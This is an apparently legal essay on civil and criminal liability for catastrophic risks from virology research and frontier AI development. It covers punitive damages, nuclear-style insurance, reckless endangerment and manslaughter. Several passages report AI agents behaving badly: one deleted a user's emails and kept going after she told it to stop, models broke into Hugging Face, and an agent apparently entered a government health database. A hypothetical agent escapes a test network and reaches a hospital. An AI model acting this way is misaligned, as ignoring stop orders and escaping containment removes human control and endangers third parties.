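A second requirement is reprehensible conduct, which the Court in *State Farm* treated as the most important consideration. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The virologists who ignored their own risk assessment might meet that test, but the developer who honestly believed its network was sealed might not. Weil would drop the requirement for AI because a careful developer can also create a catastrophic risk. He calls this a big change to ask of judges, who could not easily confine it to AI. He thinks legislatures are more likely to make it.

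A statute could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limits. A fine payable to the state would probably work better, because the ratio in *State Farm* applies to punitive damages. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, however. The proposal would be even harder to adopt in other countries. English courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow categories of cases, and French law generally does not allow them.

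To estimate *p*, Weil would have outside evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the model is capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it. The total would be a minimum, because the evaluators would not think of everything. The jury should base *p* on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model, and should not raise it merely because an accident followed.

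Experts would disagree about *p*, and the award rises in proportion to it. If one expert says 1 in 100,000 and another says 1 in 10 million, the jury has to choose between $50 billion and $500 million. Weil told AXRP that such disagreement need not matter as long as juries do not err consistently in one direction. That is too optimistic, because the errors would not cancel out. A developer pays in full when the jury sets *p* too low, but it can pay only what it owns when the jury sets *p* too high. Experts are even further apart in virology, although it has at least some records of past accidents.

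### The Price-Anderson Act

American law already combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability for nuclear power. In the 1950s companies were reluctant to build reactors because no insurer would cover a major accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit their liability and guarantee some money for victims. After an accident that the regulator declares extraordinary, operators must give up the defence that they were not at fault, so liability is strict in practice. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that claims go through the reactor's operator, so victims do not have to work out which supplier or contractor was responsible.

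US nuclear operators cover accident damage in layers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025). Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, which costs a single-reactor site about $1.1 million a year. If an accident costs more than $500 million, operators contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor in the scheme, whoever caused the accident. With 95 reactors, that can raise about $15 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge brings the total to more than $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need further help.

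The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, which was roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available and far below the cap.

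Critics object that the cap is a subsidy. An operator pays nothing for the risk of harm above $16 billion, so nuclear power looks cheaper than it is and the operator has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Farquhar and colleagues add that reactor owners do not have to set aside their $158 million in advance, so a disaster would leave the whole industry with a large uninsured debt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also criticises the government for charging essentially flat rates rather than higher rates for riskier plants.

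Defenders reply that private investors would not have put in their money without the bargain. The government at first promised to pay part of the damages, but later phased out that promise and made the industry share more of the risk. The judgment-proof problem strengthens this reply, because victims are better off with a $16 billion fund than with an unlimited claim against a company worth $1 billion. The argument does not work for a defendant with more money than the cap. A $16 billion cap on Google's AI liability, for example, would deny victims money that Google could have paid.

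*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the nuclear model to frontier AI. Developers would have strict but limited liability for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable, and insurance would be compulsory. Trout has since joined an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. In *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Henson also takes Price-Anderson as her model for public cover.

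The comparison has limits. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, notes that the nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator. A fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at once, and lawyers could spend years arguing over whether these counted as a single event. This objection is weaker in the test-network case, where one developer ran one test.

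A fund with few contributors also has to collect more from each. Five frontier developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise $15 billion after a disaster, which the richest could afford but a handful of virology laboratories could not. If each death were compensated at $10 million, a fund the size of the nuclear one would cover 1,600 deaths, which is very few for a pandemic.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators have done for damage to their plants. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch how the others behave. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer responsible, the rest of the industry could cover what it still owed.

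That proposal and the article by Farquhar and colleagues both suggest catastrophe bonds as another source of money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors in these bonds earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The investors pay in at the start, so the money is available when victims need it. In the worst disasters, though, the financial system that holds the money might fail too.

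### AI insurance in 2026

In 2026 most large insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. Allen reports that more than 60 of them have filed to exclude AI from various business policies and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves even an "alleged" use of AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were still spreading in November.

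Insurers normally rely on most customers having no accident in a given year. Allen quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who fears that one mistake by an AI provider could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on and cannot easily see how a customer uses AI.

Some cover exists. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers expressly cover some losses and exclude others, while a third group may fall under older policies written without AI in mind. Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but with low limits. Armilla covers up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million, and AIUC requires customers to pass a safety audit with tests every three months. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think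 the worries about insurability are exaggerated and expect a proper market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Allen notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to develop.

Ordinary liability policies often still pay claims for death or injury caused by a faulty AI system, so the developer in the test-network case might have some cover. That cover may not last, because in July 2026 the company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for better defences across the industry, and by early September OpenAI had not agreed.

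Frontier developers have very little insurance for their size. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, enough for 30 deaths at $10 million each. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive helps a company put money aside, but unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers, victims still depend on the parent's wealth.

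Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as it is for nuclear plants. Weil suggests in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the required amount should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could then train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford. This would restrain overconfident developers even if there were no warning accidents. A $50 million policy, which would pay for five deaths, is available now, but today's market could not supply a $10 billion one. If the law required that much cover, frontier training would probably have to stop until insurers or the government offered it.

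## Recklessness and the crime of endangering others

Tort law can do little about the versions of the two hypothetical cases in which no harm results, but a prosecutor may be able to charge reckless endangerment, a crime in many American states. The offence as written is broad enough to cover virologists and AI developers, but prosecutors mostly use it against people who misuse guns and cars, and parts of its definition are hard to apply to research.

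### The Model Penal Code's definitions

Section 211.2 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it creates a substantial risk of death, permanently disfigures someone or takes away the use of part of the body for a long time. The section applies to danger created by any means, so a legislature need not mention viruses or software to cover them.

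The penalties are usually light. The Vermont General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* sets a maximum of a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. New York also has a felony version, the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, but it requires prosecutors to prove a grave risk of death and "depraved indifference to human life".

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* defines recklessness. A person is reckless about a result if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause it. Given what he was trying to do and what he knew, ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his position. A prosecutor therefore has to establish four things:

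1. awareness: the defendant knew about the risk and went ahead
2. a substantial risk
3. an unjustifiable risk, meaning that the purpose of the conduct was not worth it
4. a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct, not just an ordinary lapse.

Awareness separates recklessness from criminal negligence, which the Code defines as a gross failure to notice a risk of the same kind. The other three requirements overlap, and scholars disagree about whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" are separate tests or a single one. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* dropped "unjustifiable" but kept awareness of a substantial risk and a gross deviation. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, jurors consider the degree of risk, the defendant's purpose and knowledge, and how far the conduct fell below ordinary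 care, then decide whether to condemn the conduct. Although this is a sensible way to judge a driver, it gives a scientist little idea in advance of which experiments are crimes.

### People v. Hall

Nathan Hall operated a ski lift at Vail, Colorado, and had raced on skis in high school. On the last day of the 1997 season, he finished his shift and skied straight down a steep, bumpy run, leaning back with his arms out for balance. An expert skier thought Hall passed him at about three times his speed. Hall flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit and killed a man named Cobb.

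Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, but two lower courts found too little evidence for a trial. The second court reasoned that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not, and that skiing too fast seldom kills anyone. A detective who had worked in the county for eleven years knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain.

In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected that reading and sent Hall to trial. The court held that whether a risk is substantial depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger, the victim will probably survive, but the risk is still substantial. A high probability of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk.

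The justices treated justification separately, drawing partly on Treiman's *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code* (1981). A surgeon may perform an operation with a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it. They also warned judges against describing conduct too generally. Driving a truck is not normally reckless, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway can be. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor in the laboratory case should have to show that making this strain more transmissible at a lower biosafety level than the team itself had recommended was reckless, not that influenza research in general is.

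The justices in *Hall* decided only that a jury could reasonably find recklessness. They allowed jurors to infer that Hall was aware of the danger from his training, or from what a reasonable skier would have realised, but not to convict him of recklessness for a danger he had failed to see. The jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide instead, evidently because jurors were not sure that even a trained racer had been aware that he might kill someone. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing* reports that he received 90 days in jail. The Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *People v. Hall* (2002).

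### A small chance of a great many deaths

The revolver is an easy case because one person faces a large risk, but a pandemic from a laboratory is harder. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the chance of causing one is 0.01% per laboratory per year. If the pandemic would kill 20 million of the world's 8 billion people, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths per laboratory per year, but any one person's chance of dying is only 1 in 4 million, roughly the risk of a 20-mile drive on American roads.

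| Conduct | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths | Risk to each person exposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pulling the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers | 1 in 6 | 0.17 | 1 in 6 |
| Firing once, blindly, into a crowd of 50,000 (assuming an even chance of killing someone) | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Running the laboratory for a year | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 4 million |

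If "substantial" refers to the probability that somebody will die, the laboratory looks safe compared with either gunman. If it refers to expected harm, a year of the laboratory's work is as bad as pulling the revolver's trigger 12,000 times. If it refers to the risk to each individual, the laboratory is safer than many things people unthinkingly do to one another every day.

The individual reading is the easiest to reject, because it would also excuse the man who fires into the crowd. Each spectator faces a risk of only 1 in 100,000, and the shooter's excuse would grow stronger as the crowd grew. *Hall* also counts against this reading, because the justices accepted that a defendant can be reckless about the death of "another generally" without endangering any specific individual.

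Probability alone does not determine whether a risk is substantial either, because *Hall* expressly requires judges to consider the magnitude of the harm. However, the justices were comparing death with minor injuries, and did not discuss whether 20 million possible deaths make a risk more substantial than one does. It would be odd if the number made no difference, since most people would take far greater precautions against 20 million deaths than against one.

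A test based on expected harm has the opposite defect of covering almost everything. Even Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, comes to about 0.04 expected deaths a year if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people. That is a quarter of the expected deaths from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, but a jury is unlikely to consider a researcher a quarter as reckless as the person holding the revolver when the accident is so improbable.

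The best reading is probably that the number of possible victims should lower the probability a court requires, but that the probability must still be one a law-abiding person would take seriously. On this reading, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 20 million people is substantial, but Fouchier's figure is not. Under *Hall*, the question is one of fact for the jury, so two juries could disagree about the same laboratory.

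A prosecutor would have more trouble with the evidence than with the definition. Experts disagree so widely about the risk that a jury could easily have a reasonable doubt. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk. A virologist who sincerely believes Fouchier's estimate is not consciously disregarding a substantial risk, even if the estimate is badly wrong. Civil law would treat such a belief as negligence if it was unreasonable.

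### Danger to a particular person

Some courts also ask who was in danger. Isidore Griego had been arrested seven times for drink-driving before December 2005, when a Colorado police officer saw him weaving along a road at night without lights. The nearest oncoming driver pulled over at least 100 feet away. The following October, an officer found him drunk and asleep at the wheel with the engine running, the car in gear and nobody nearby. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to recklessly kill "any and all members of the public in his vicinity", and a jury convicted him.

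In *People v. Griego* (2018), a majority of the Colorado Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to identify a discernible person at risk, and that danger to the public at large was not enough. Otherwise, prosecutors could turn almost any case of drunk or very fast driving into a serious felony. The ruling concerned attempted manslaughter and assault, not reckless endangerment. But Colorado's endangerment statute also refers to "another person", and a virologist's lawyer would cite *Griego* if the only potential victims were the public at large.

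States also differ over whether the danger has to be real. In *State v. Meier* (1988), the North Dakota Supreme Court held that creating a potential for harm is enough, even if it turns out that nobody was in danger. It declined to follow Vermont's highest court, which, according to *State v. Meier*, had overruled its own earlier decision that it makes no difference whether a gun is loaded. Vermont's statute now presumes danger when someone knowingly points even an unloaded gun at another person, but the presumption covers only firearms. A strain that spreads among ferrets and later proves unable to infect people is similar to an unloaded gun. Its makers could be guilty in North Dakota but not under the Vermont court's later ruling.

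### The argument from developers' own estimates

Virologists who do this work tend to insist that it is safe. Several leaders of frontier AI companies have done the reverse, and some people think they have thereby confessed to a crime. Linda Falcão, a lawyer, makes this case in Resistbot's *Tech CEO Threatening Our Lives*, an open letter that asks state officials to prosecute the chief executives for reckless endangerment. She cites estimates of the chance that AI ends humanity: 10% from Sam Altman of OpenAI, 10% to 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

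1. The leaders of frontier developers believe there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone.
2. They are therefore aware of a risk that their own conduct creates.
3. That risk is substantial.
4. Neither the benefits of AI nor the behaviour of competitors justifies it.
5. Carrying on regardless is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.

The public record supports the first premise, about what the leaders believe, less well than Falcão suggests. The fullest collection of their statements is in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a civil suit against five developers. According to the complaint, Amodei's 25% was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which is not the same as extinction. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but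 that there would be great companies in the meantime. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in another suit against OpenAI concedes that Altman was probably joking.

Other statements are harder to dismiss as jokes. Altman also wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. In November 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Lawyers help companies word such documents carefully, partly because investors can sue over false statements. But lawyers also encourage companies to list every conceivable danger, so a warning is better evidence that someone considered the risk than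 that anyone thought it likely.

The second premise, that the defendant was aware of a risk from his own conduct, is the weakest. The Code requires that he disregarded a risk that a result would follow from *his* conduct. But figures like 10% or 25% usually describe the risk from AI development worldwide, so an executive could believe one and still think the company's next model harmless. The executive could even believe that the company's work reduces the total risk, because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

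A defendant who holds that last belief may still be aware of the risk. A man in a street race may sincerely think he is the safest driver in it and still know that he could kill a pedestrian. The prosecutor would have to show that the defendant had the same kind of knowledge about a particular training run or test. A warning from the company's own evaluators about one model would be much better evidence than a risk estimate given on a podcast.

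**A substantial risk.** The third premise is the easiest to defend if the first two hold. The three readings of "substantial" differ little when the possible harm is extinction, because either everyone dies or nobody does. A 10% chance of extinction is a 10% risk to each person and 800 million expected deaths. Even if one training run accounted for only a thousandth of that, it would expose every person alive to a 1-in-10,000 risk, 400 times the risk in the pandemic example. *Griego* would not be much of an obstacle, since every person in Colorado would be a discernible victim.

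**Benefits.** Developers would say that AI may cure diseases and make billions of people richer. The *Model Penal Code* lets a jury consider the purpose of the conduct, and the surgeon in *Hall* shows that a good enough purpose can justify a very high risk. But the patient who bears that risk also stands to benefit, will die without the operation and can normally refuse it, whereas the public has not agreed to bear the risks of AI development.

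About 60 million people die each year, so AI would have to prevent every death on Earth for more than 13 years to outweigh 800 million expected deaths. A developer that thinks the risk from its next model is one in a billion has a much easier case, because a medical breakthrough could save far more people than the eight expected to die. In either case, the jury should weigh the risk against the additional benefits of taking it, not against the total value of AI. If a slower or more careful programme would have brought most of the same benefits, those benefits do not justify the additional danger.

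David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who now campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, complains in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) that Anthropic dropped a commitment not to release potentially catastrophic systems on the grounds that others were racing ahead. He writes that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse.

He is right about the bare excuse. A better version would rely on the Code's choice-of-evils defence, which can justify a crime that prevents a greater harm. A cautious developer could argue that it builds dangerous models so that reckless ones do not build them first. It would have to show that its participation makes a catastrophe less likely, which is hard when its progress spurs on its rivals. Under the Code, a person who was reckless in bringing about the emergency also cannot use this defence against a charge of recklessness. The companies that started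 the race would have trouble showing that this rule does not apply to them.

**Gross deviation and industry practice.** A developer's lawyers would argue that every leading company trains models in much the same way, with funding from investors and governments among its customers. In tort, *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find an entire industry careless, but no well-known American decision settles whether an industry's ordinary practice can also be a *gross* deviation. The Code's wording could support that finding, because it refers to a law-abiding person in the actor's situation, not a typical member of the actor's profession. Jurors would still have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that thousands of respected engineers, working in the open, had all fallen far below the standard. A company that took noticeably less care than its rivals would be much easier to prosecute.

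The Code also protects people who reasonably rely on official permission that later turns out to be legally wrong. Neither Congress's failure to ban frontier AI nor, in the laboratory case, approval by the team's own institution is official permission. Setting the biosafety level does not by itself make the institution a public authority.

A prosecutor could use the developers' public risk estimates to help show that they knew of the general danger, but the estimates do not show that a particular person knew a particular act was dangerous.

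### Calls for a prosecution in 2026

Krueger wrote in March 2026 that creating AI systems that could go rogue and kill people is endangerment, and that prosecution "should be on the table". By then he could cite several small incidents, including one in which a Meta safety director's agent deleted her emails in bulk and kept going after she told it to stop. That incident shows a loss of control, but deleting emails does not endanger anyone's life.

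The main attempt to halt frontier AI development is a civil suit, which is the clearest sign of the obstacles to criminal prosecution. On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology among their lawyers, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco (AP, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, 2026). The plaintiffs seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law, so they need neither a prosecutor's cooperation nor proof beyond reasonable doubt.

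Even people who favour a prosecution admit that American courts are reluctant to speculate in criminal cases about what might kill people. Criminal law deals best with conduct of a kind that has killed before, and nobody has died in an AI takeover. One reply is to compare AI development more broadly with shoddy work on a system that people's safety depends on. The justices in *Hall* cited a Connecticut case in which a man had wired a 120-volt heater into a 240-volt circuit, creating a risk of a catastrophic fire. But courts already knew how faulty wiring starts fires, whereas a jury in an AI case would hear competing predictions.

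Commentators also often doubt that prosecutors could prove knowledge. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, and commentary on it suggests what an endangerment case would need. The law firm Jones Walker expects prosecutors to look for documented awareness, repeated warnings and a decision to continue despite them. In TalkAndroid's *Could AI creators finally face criminal charges*, the law professor Matthew Tokson says the internal evidence would probably have to be "overwhelming". A guide for lawyers in Just Security says it is uncertain how prosecutors and courts will respond to such cases.

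Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, may be of little use to a prosecutor as an inside witness. Fortune (2026) quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz's objection that he had offered no proof of specific instances of negligence. A general accusation of gambling with lives adds little to what the chief executives have already said. A prosecutor would want dates, test results and the names of the people who saw them.

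The awareness requirement may also reward ignorance. In May, Fortune (2026) warned that proposals to make AI companies report dangerous users might lead companies to monitor less, so as not to acquire knowledge that triggers a duty. Executives have a similar incentive here, because they cannot have disregarded the conclusions of a risk assessment they never commissioned. The Code partly addresses this by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but that rule does not cover someone who takes care never to suspect anything.

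### England, France and Canada

England's nearest equivalent is easier to prove and carries a much heavier penalty. Under section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, a person commits public nuisance by intentionally or recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public or a section of it. Serious harm includes death, injury and disease, and the maximum sentence is ten years. English recklessness means being aware of a risk that it is unreasonable to take in the circumstances. The risk need not be "substantial", so an English jury could simply consider whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic was worth taking. The objection in *Griego* would not arise either, because the offence specifically covers danger to the public. A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence, and a scientist would no doubt cite the value of the research. Prosecutors have so far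 used the section mainly against protesters who block roads.

French law is narrower. Article 223-1 of the Penal Code punishes anyone who directly exposes another person to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability by a manifestly deliberate breach of a particular safety obligation imposed by statute or regulation. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €15,000. Judges don't have to decide how to treat tiny probabilities of harm, because officials have already decided what is too dangerous. Researchers also have clear notice of what they may not do.

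The case against the virologists would depend on which rule they broke. Their own risk assessment is not a regulation, but European law requires laboratories to match their containment to the risk of the genetically modified microbes they handle, so working below the required level in France could well be the breach that a prosecutor needs. The AI developer faces less risk of prosecution. European rules require the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but that duty is probably too general to count as a particular obligation, and no rule specifies how to seal a test network. The requirement that the risk be "immediate" is a further barrier to any prosecution over extinction, which even pessimists expect only from future systems.

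Canada's offence of common nuisance lies between the two. A person commits it by endangering the lives, safety or health of the public through an unlawful act or a failure to carry out a legal duty, and can go to prison for up to two years. In the leading case, which closely resembles the laboratory case, a man named Thornton gave blood to the Red Cross although he knew he had HIV. Screening caught the donation, so no patient received it. According to the HIV Justice Network's *Canada* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his conviction because he had breached a duty of care in giving the blood and had endangered the public.

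Thornton's lawyers pointed out that screening made an infection unlikely. Ontario's appeal court answered that when the potential harm is catastrophic, even a slight chance of it endangers the public. That reasoning would help a virologist's prosecutor because it directly supports weighing the size of the harm. In a later case excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, Newfoundland's appeal court added that such a donation endangers "unidentified members of society". But Canadian courts would not rely on expected harm alone. In a sexual assault case about undisclosed HIV, the Supreme Court of Canada (2012) asked whether there was a "realistic possibility" of transmission. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures might pass that test, but Fouchier's would not.

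### The two cases when nobody is hurt

In the laboratory case, a prosecutor in an American state would do best to build the charge around the exposed worker rather than the risk of a pandemic. The worker was a discernible person whose chance of serious illness was far higher than 1 in 4 million, so this approach avoids both *Griego* and most of the argument about what "substantial" means. The defence would reply that laboratory staff know their work carries risks, but this worker may not have known that the team had overruled its own assessment.

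The written assessment is strong evidence that the virologists were aware of the danger. It also damages any defence based on the benefits of the research, because the team could have learned the same things at the higher biosafety level and saved only some time and money by working at the lower one. The virologists' best answer is that they honestly changed their minds about the danger. If they recorded their reasons at the time, a jury might well have a reasonable doubt. If nothing in the files explains the change, a conviction seems quite possible, and in England or Canada the prosecutor could also rely on the danger to everyone outside the building.

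The test-network case is stronger on conduct but weaker on state of mind. When a hospital's computers fail, its patients are in real danger until staff restore the systems, so even a court that requires actual danger to identifiable people should be satisfied. But the developer thought its network was sealed. Under the Code, an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the defendant was not reckless, and believing that an agent cannot escape is such a mistake.

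The prosecutor would answer that, after the Hugging Face break-in, nobody in the industry could still be confident that a sealed environment would contain an agent. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund also alleges that an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database. A developer that had read the news and still lowered its agent's safeguards without checking the network may have been aware that the agent could escape.

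The developer must also have been aware of a danger to life, but most known escapes have led to lost data, financial loss or embarrassment. Unless the developer knew that the agent tended to attack hospitals or other systems that lives depend on, a jury would probably find criminal negligence, which is not enough for reckless endangerment. The case for recklessness would be much stronger if an engineer had written before the test that nobody had checked the agent's containment and that the agent might shut down a hospital.

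## Manslaughter, and past prosecutions of researchers and engineers

When someone dies, a prosecutor can bring homicide charges, which carry much longer sentences than reckless endangerment. Some homicide offences do not require the defendant to have noticed the risk. But the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant's conduct caused the death, which is often the hardest element to prove when research goes wrong.

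### Careless killing in American law

*Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, reprinted by H2O, has two offences for people who kill without meaning to. Recklessly causing a death is manslaughter under section 210.3, with a maximum of ten years in prison, and negligently causing one is negligent homicide under section 210.4, with a maximum of five. Only manslaughter requires awareness of the risk, but simple carelessness is not enough for either offence. A reckless killing can be murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life", as firing into a crowd might.

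Massachusetts judges recognised no common-law crime of negligent killing, but they defined recklessness broadly. The leading decision, *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), followed a fire that killed 492 people at the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub. A 16-year-old employee lit a match to see a light bulb, and an artificial palm tree apparently caught fire. Customers ran for the emergency exits and found them locked, blocked or hidden. One door had a panic bar, but a separate lock kept it shut, and staff kept the key in an office desk.

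Barnett Welansky, who controlled the club, had been in hospital for twelve days. A jury still convicted him on 19 counts of manslaughter, and he received 12 to 15 years in prison. The same jury acquitted his brother and an employee, who had taken over some of his duties while he was ill.

The state's highest court upheld the convictions on grounds that would help a prosecutor of researchers. Welansky's absence did not excuse him, because he had set up the system and knew it would continue without him. The prosecutor also did not have to prove that he caused the fire. Fire is a constant danger in a crowded club, and his disregard for the exits made it deadly. Similarly, a laboratory head could be responsible for poor containment without being responsible for the slip that exposed a worker. The court also held that if a man knew facts that would alert a reasonable person to the danger, that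 was equivalent to knowing the danger. He could therefore be reckless "although he himself thought he was careful". In a state that follows the Model Penal Code, such a man would normally be guilty of negligent homicide at most.

### Gross negligence manslaughter in England

English law does not require awareness either. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to notice that the tube supplying his patient with oxygen had come loose during an operation. The patient died, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction for gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) brings most serious criminal cases in England, and the CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* tells its prosecutors to prove five elements:

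1. the defendant owed the victim a duty of care
2. the defendant negligently breached that duty
3. it was reasonably foreseeable that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death
4. the breach caused the death
5. the breach was so exceptionally bad that it deserves criminal punishment.

To convict, jurors must be sure that the defendant's conduct was worse than a serious or even very serious mistake. A professional also commits no breach if a responsible body of specialists would have accepted what they did, a defence that American tort law does not generally allow. A few respected virologists could therefore defeat a charge by testifying that the precautions were adequate, whereas under *The T.J. Hooper* an American civil jury can find a whole industry careless.

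The third element also makes it harder to prosecute cases about small chances of enormous harm. Albion Chambers, a group of barristers, summarises a 2020 ruling as holding that a serious risk must be "much more than minimal or remote". A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a pandemic could easily count as remote, however many people it might kill. The risk must also be of death, not just injury. England's public nuisance offence may therefore be easier to prove than manslaughter, even after people have died.

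### The researcher who does not look

In February 2012, Honey Rose, an optometrist in Ipswich, examined seven-year-old Vincent Barker and recorded no concerns. Photographs of the back of his eyes, taken the same morning, showed swelling, and he should have been sent to hospital urgently. Rose had a statutory duty to examine the back of his eyes and failed to do so properly. Five months later, a build-up of fluid in his brain killed him. A jury convicted her of manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended two-year sentence.

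In *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), the Court of Appeal ruled that jurors could not take into account what Rose would have known if she had done her job, and quashed her conviction. The CPS explains that jurors must assess the risk from what the defendant knew at the time of the breach. An obvious risk is one that is already clear, "not one which might become apparent on further investigation". The judges feared that otherwise a professional who skipped a routine test would be guilty of manslaughter whenever the test would have revealed a fatal condition. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) points out that the same law applies to workplace safety as to medicine.

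Suppose two virology teams do the same experiment at the same inadequate biosafety level, with the same fatal result. Only one team wrote a risk assessment, which recommended better containment. Under *Rose*, that team would be much easier to convict, although the other was arguably more careless. An AI developer that never tested whether its agent could attack other computers would likewise be harder to convict than one that ran the test and ignored the result.

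A defendant loses this advantage if the danger was obvious without any test. In *Winterton v R* (2018), a construction site manager appealed to the Court of Appeal against his conviction over the death of a labourer in a collapsed trench. The trench was about two metres deep, with unsupported vertical sides in unstable ground. Andrew Winterton argued that he had never seen it in a dangerous state and that, after *Rose*, jurors could not consider what he should have known. The court rejected his appeal because he visited the site daily and the collapse was a question of "when" and not "if", so he had either seen the danger or been wilfully blind to it. His four-year sentence stood. A laboratory head who walks past a broken air seal every morning is in the same position as Winterton.

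Earlier accidents can also make a danger plain. Hongchi Xiao ran workshops in slapping and stretching, which he promoted as an alternative to medicine. In 2015, a six-year-old diabetic whose parents had stopped his insulin died after a workshop in Sydney. The next year, a 71-year-old diabetic became very ill without insulin at Xiao's workshop in Bulgaria and recovered when she took it again. She died a few months later after stopping her insulin at another of his workshops, in England. In July 2026, the Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction (*Hongchi Xiao v R*), for which he had received ten years in prison and a further five on licence. The court added that a waiver the woman had signed had no legal effect, because a statute forbids people to exclude liability for deaths they negligently cause. The same rule would prevent a laboratory from using a consent form signed by its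 staff to exclude that liability.

But courts do not automatically treat a boss as knowing about a warning that an employee received. Crimeline's *Mohammed Kuddas [2019] EWCA Crim 837; [2019] 2 Cr App R 16* describes the death of a 15-year-old girl with a nut allergy after a takeaway meal. Her friend had typed "Nuts, prawns" into the online order. The restaurant's former owner, who still worked there, saw the comment, but the director who was cooking that night did not know about it. The appeal judges quashed the director's conviction because the trial judge had told jurors to treat him as if he did know. In a large AI company, one team may receive a safety warning that the team deciding to start a test has not seen.

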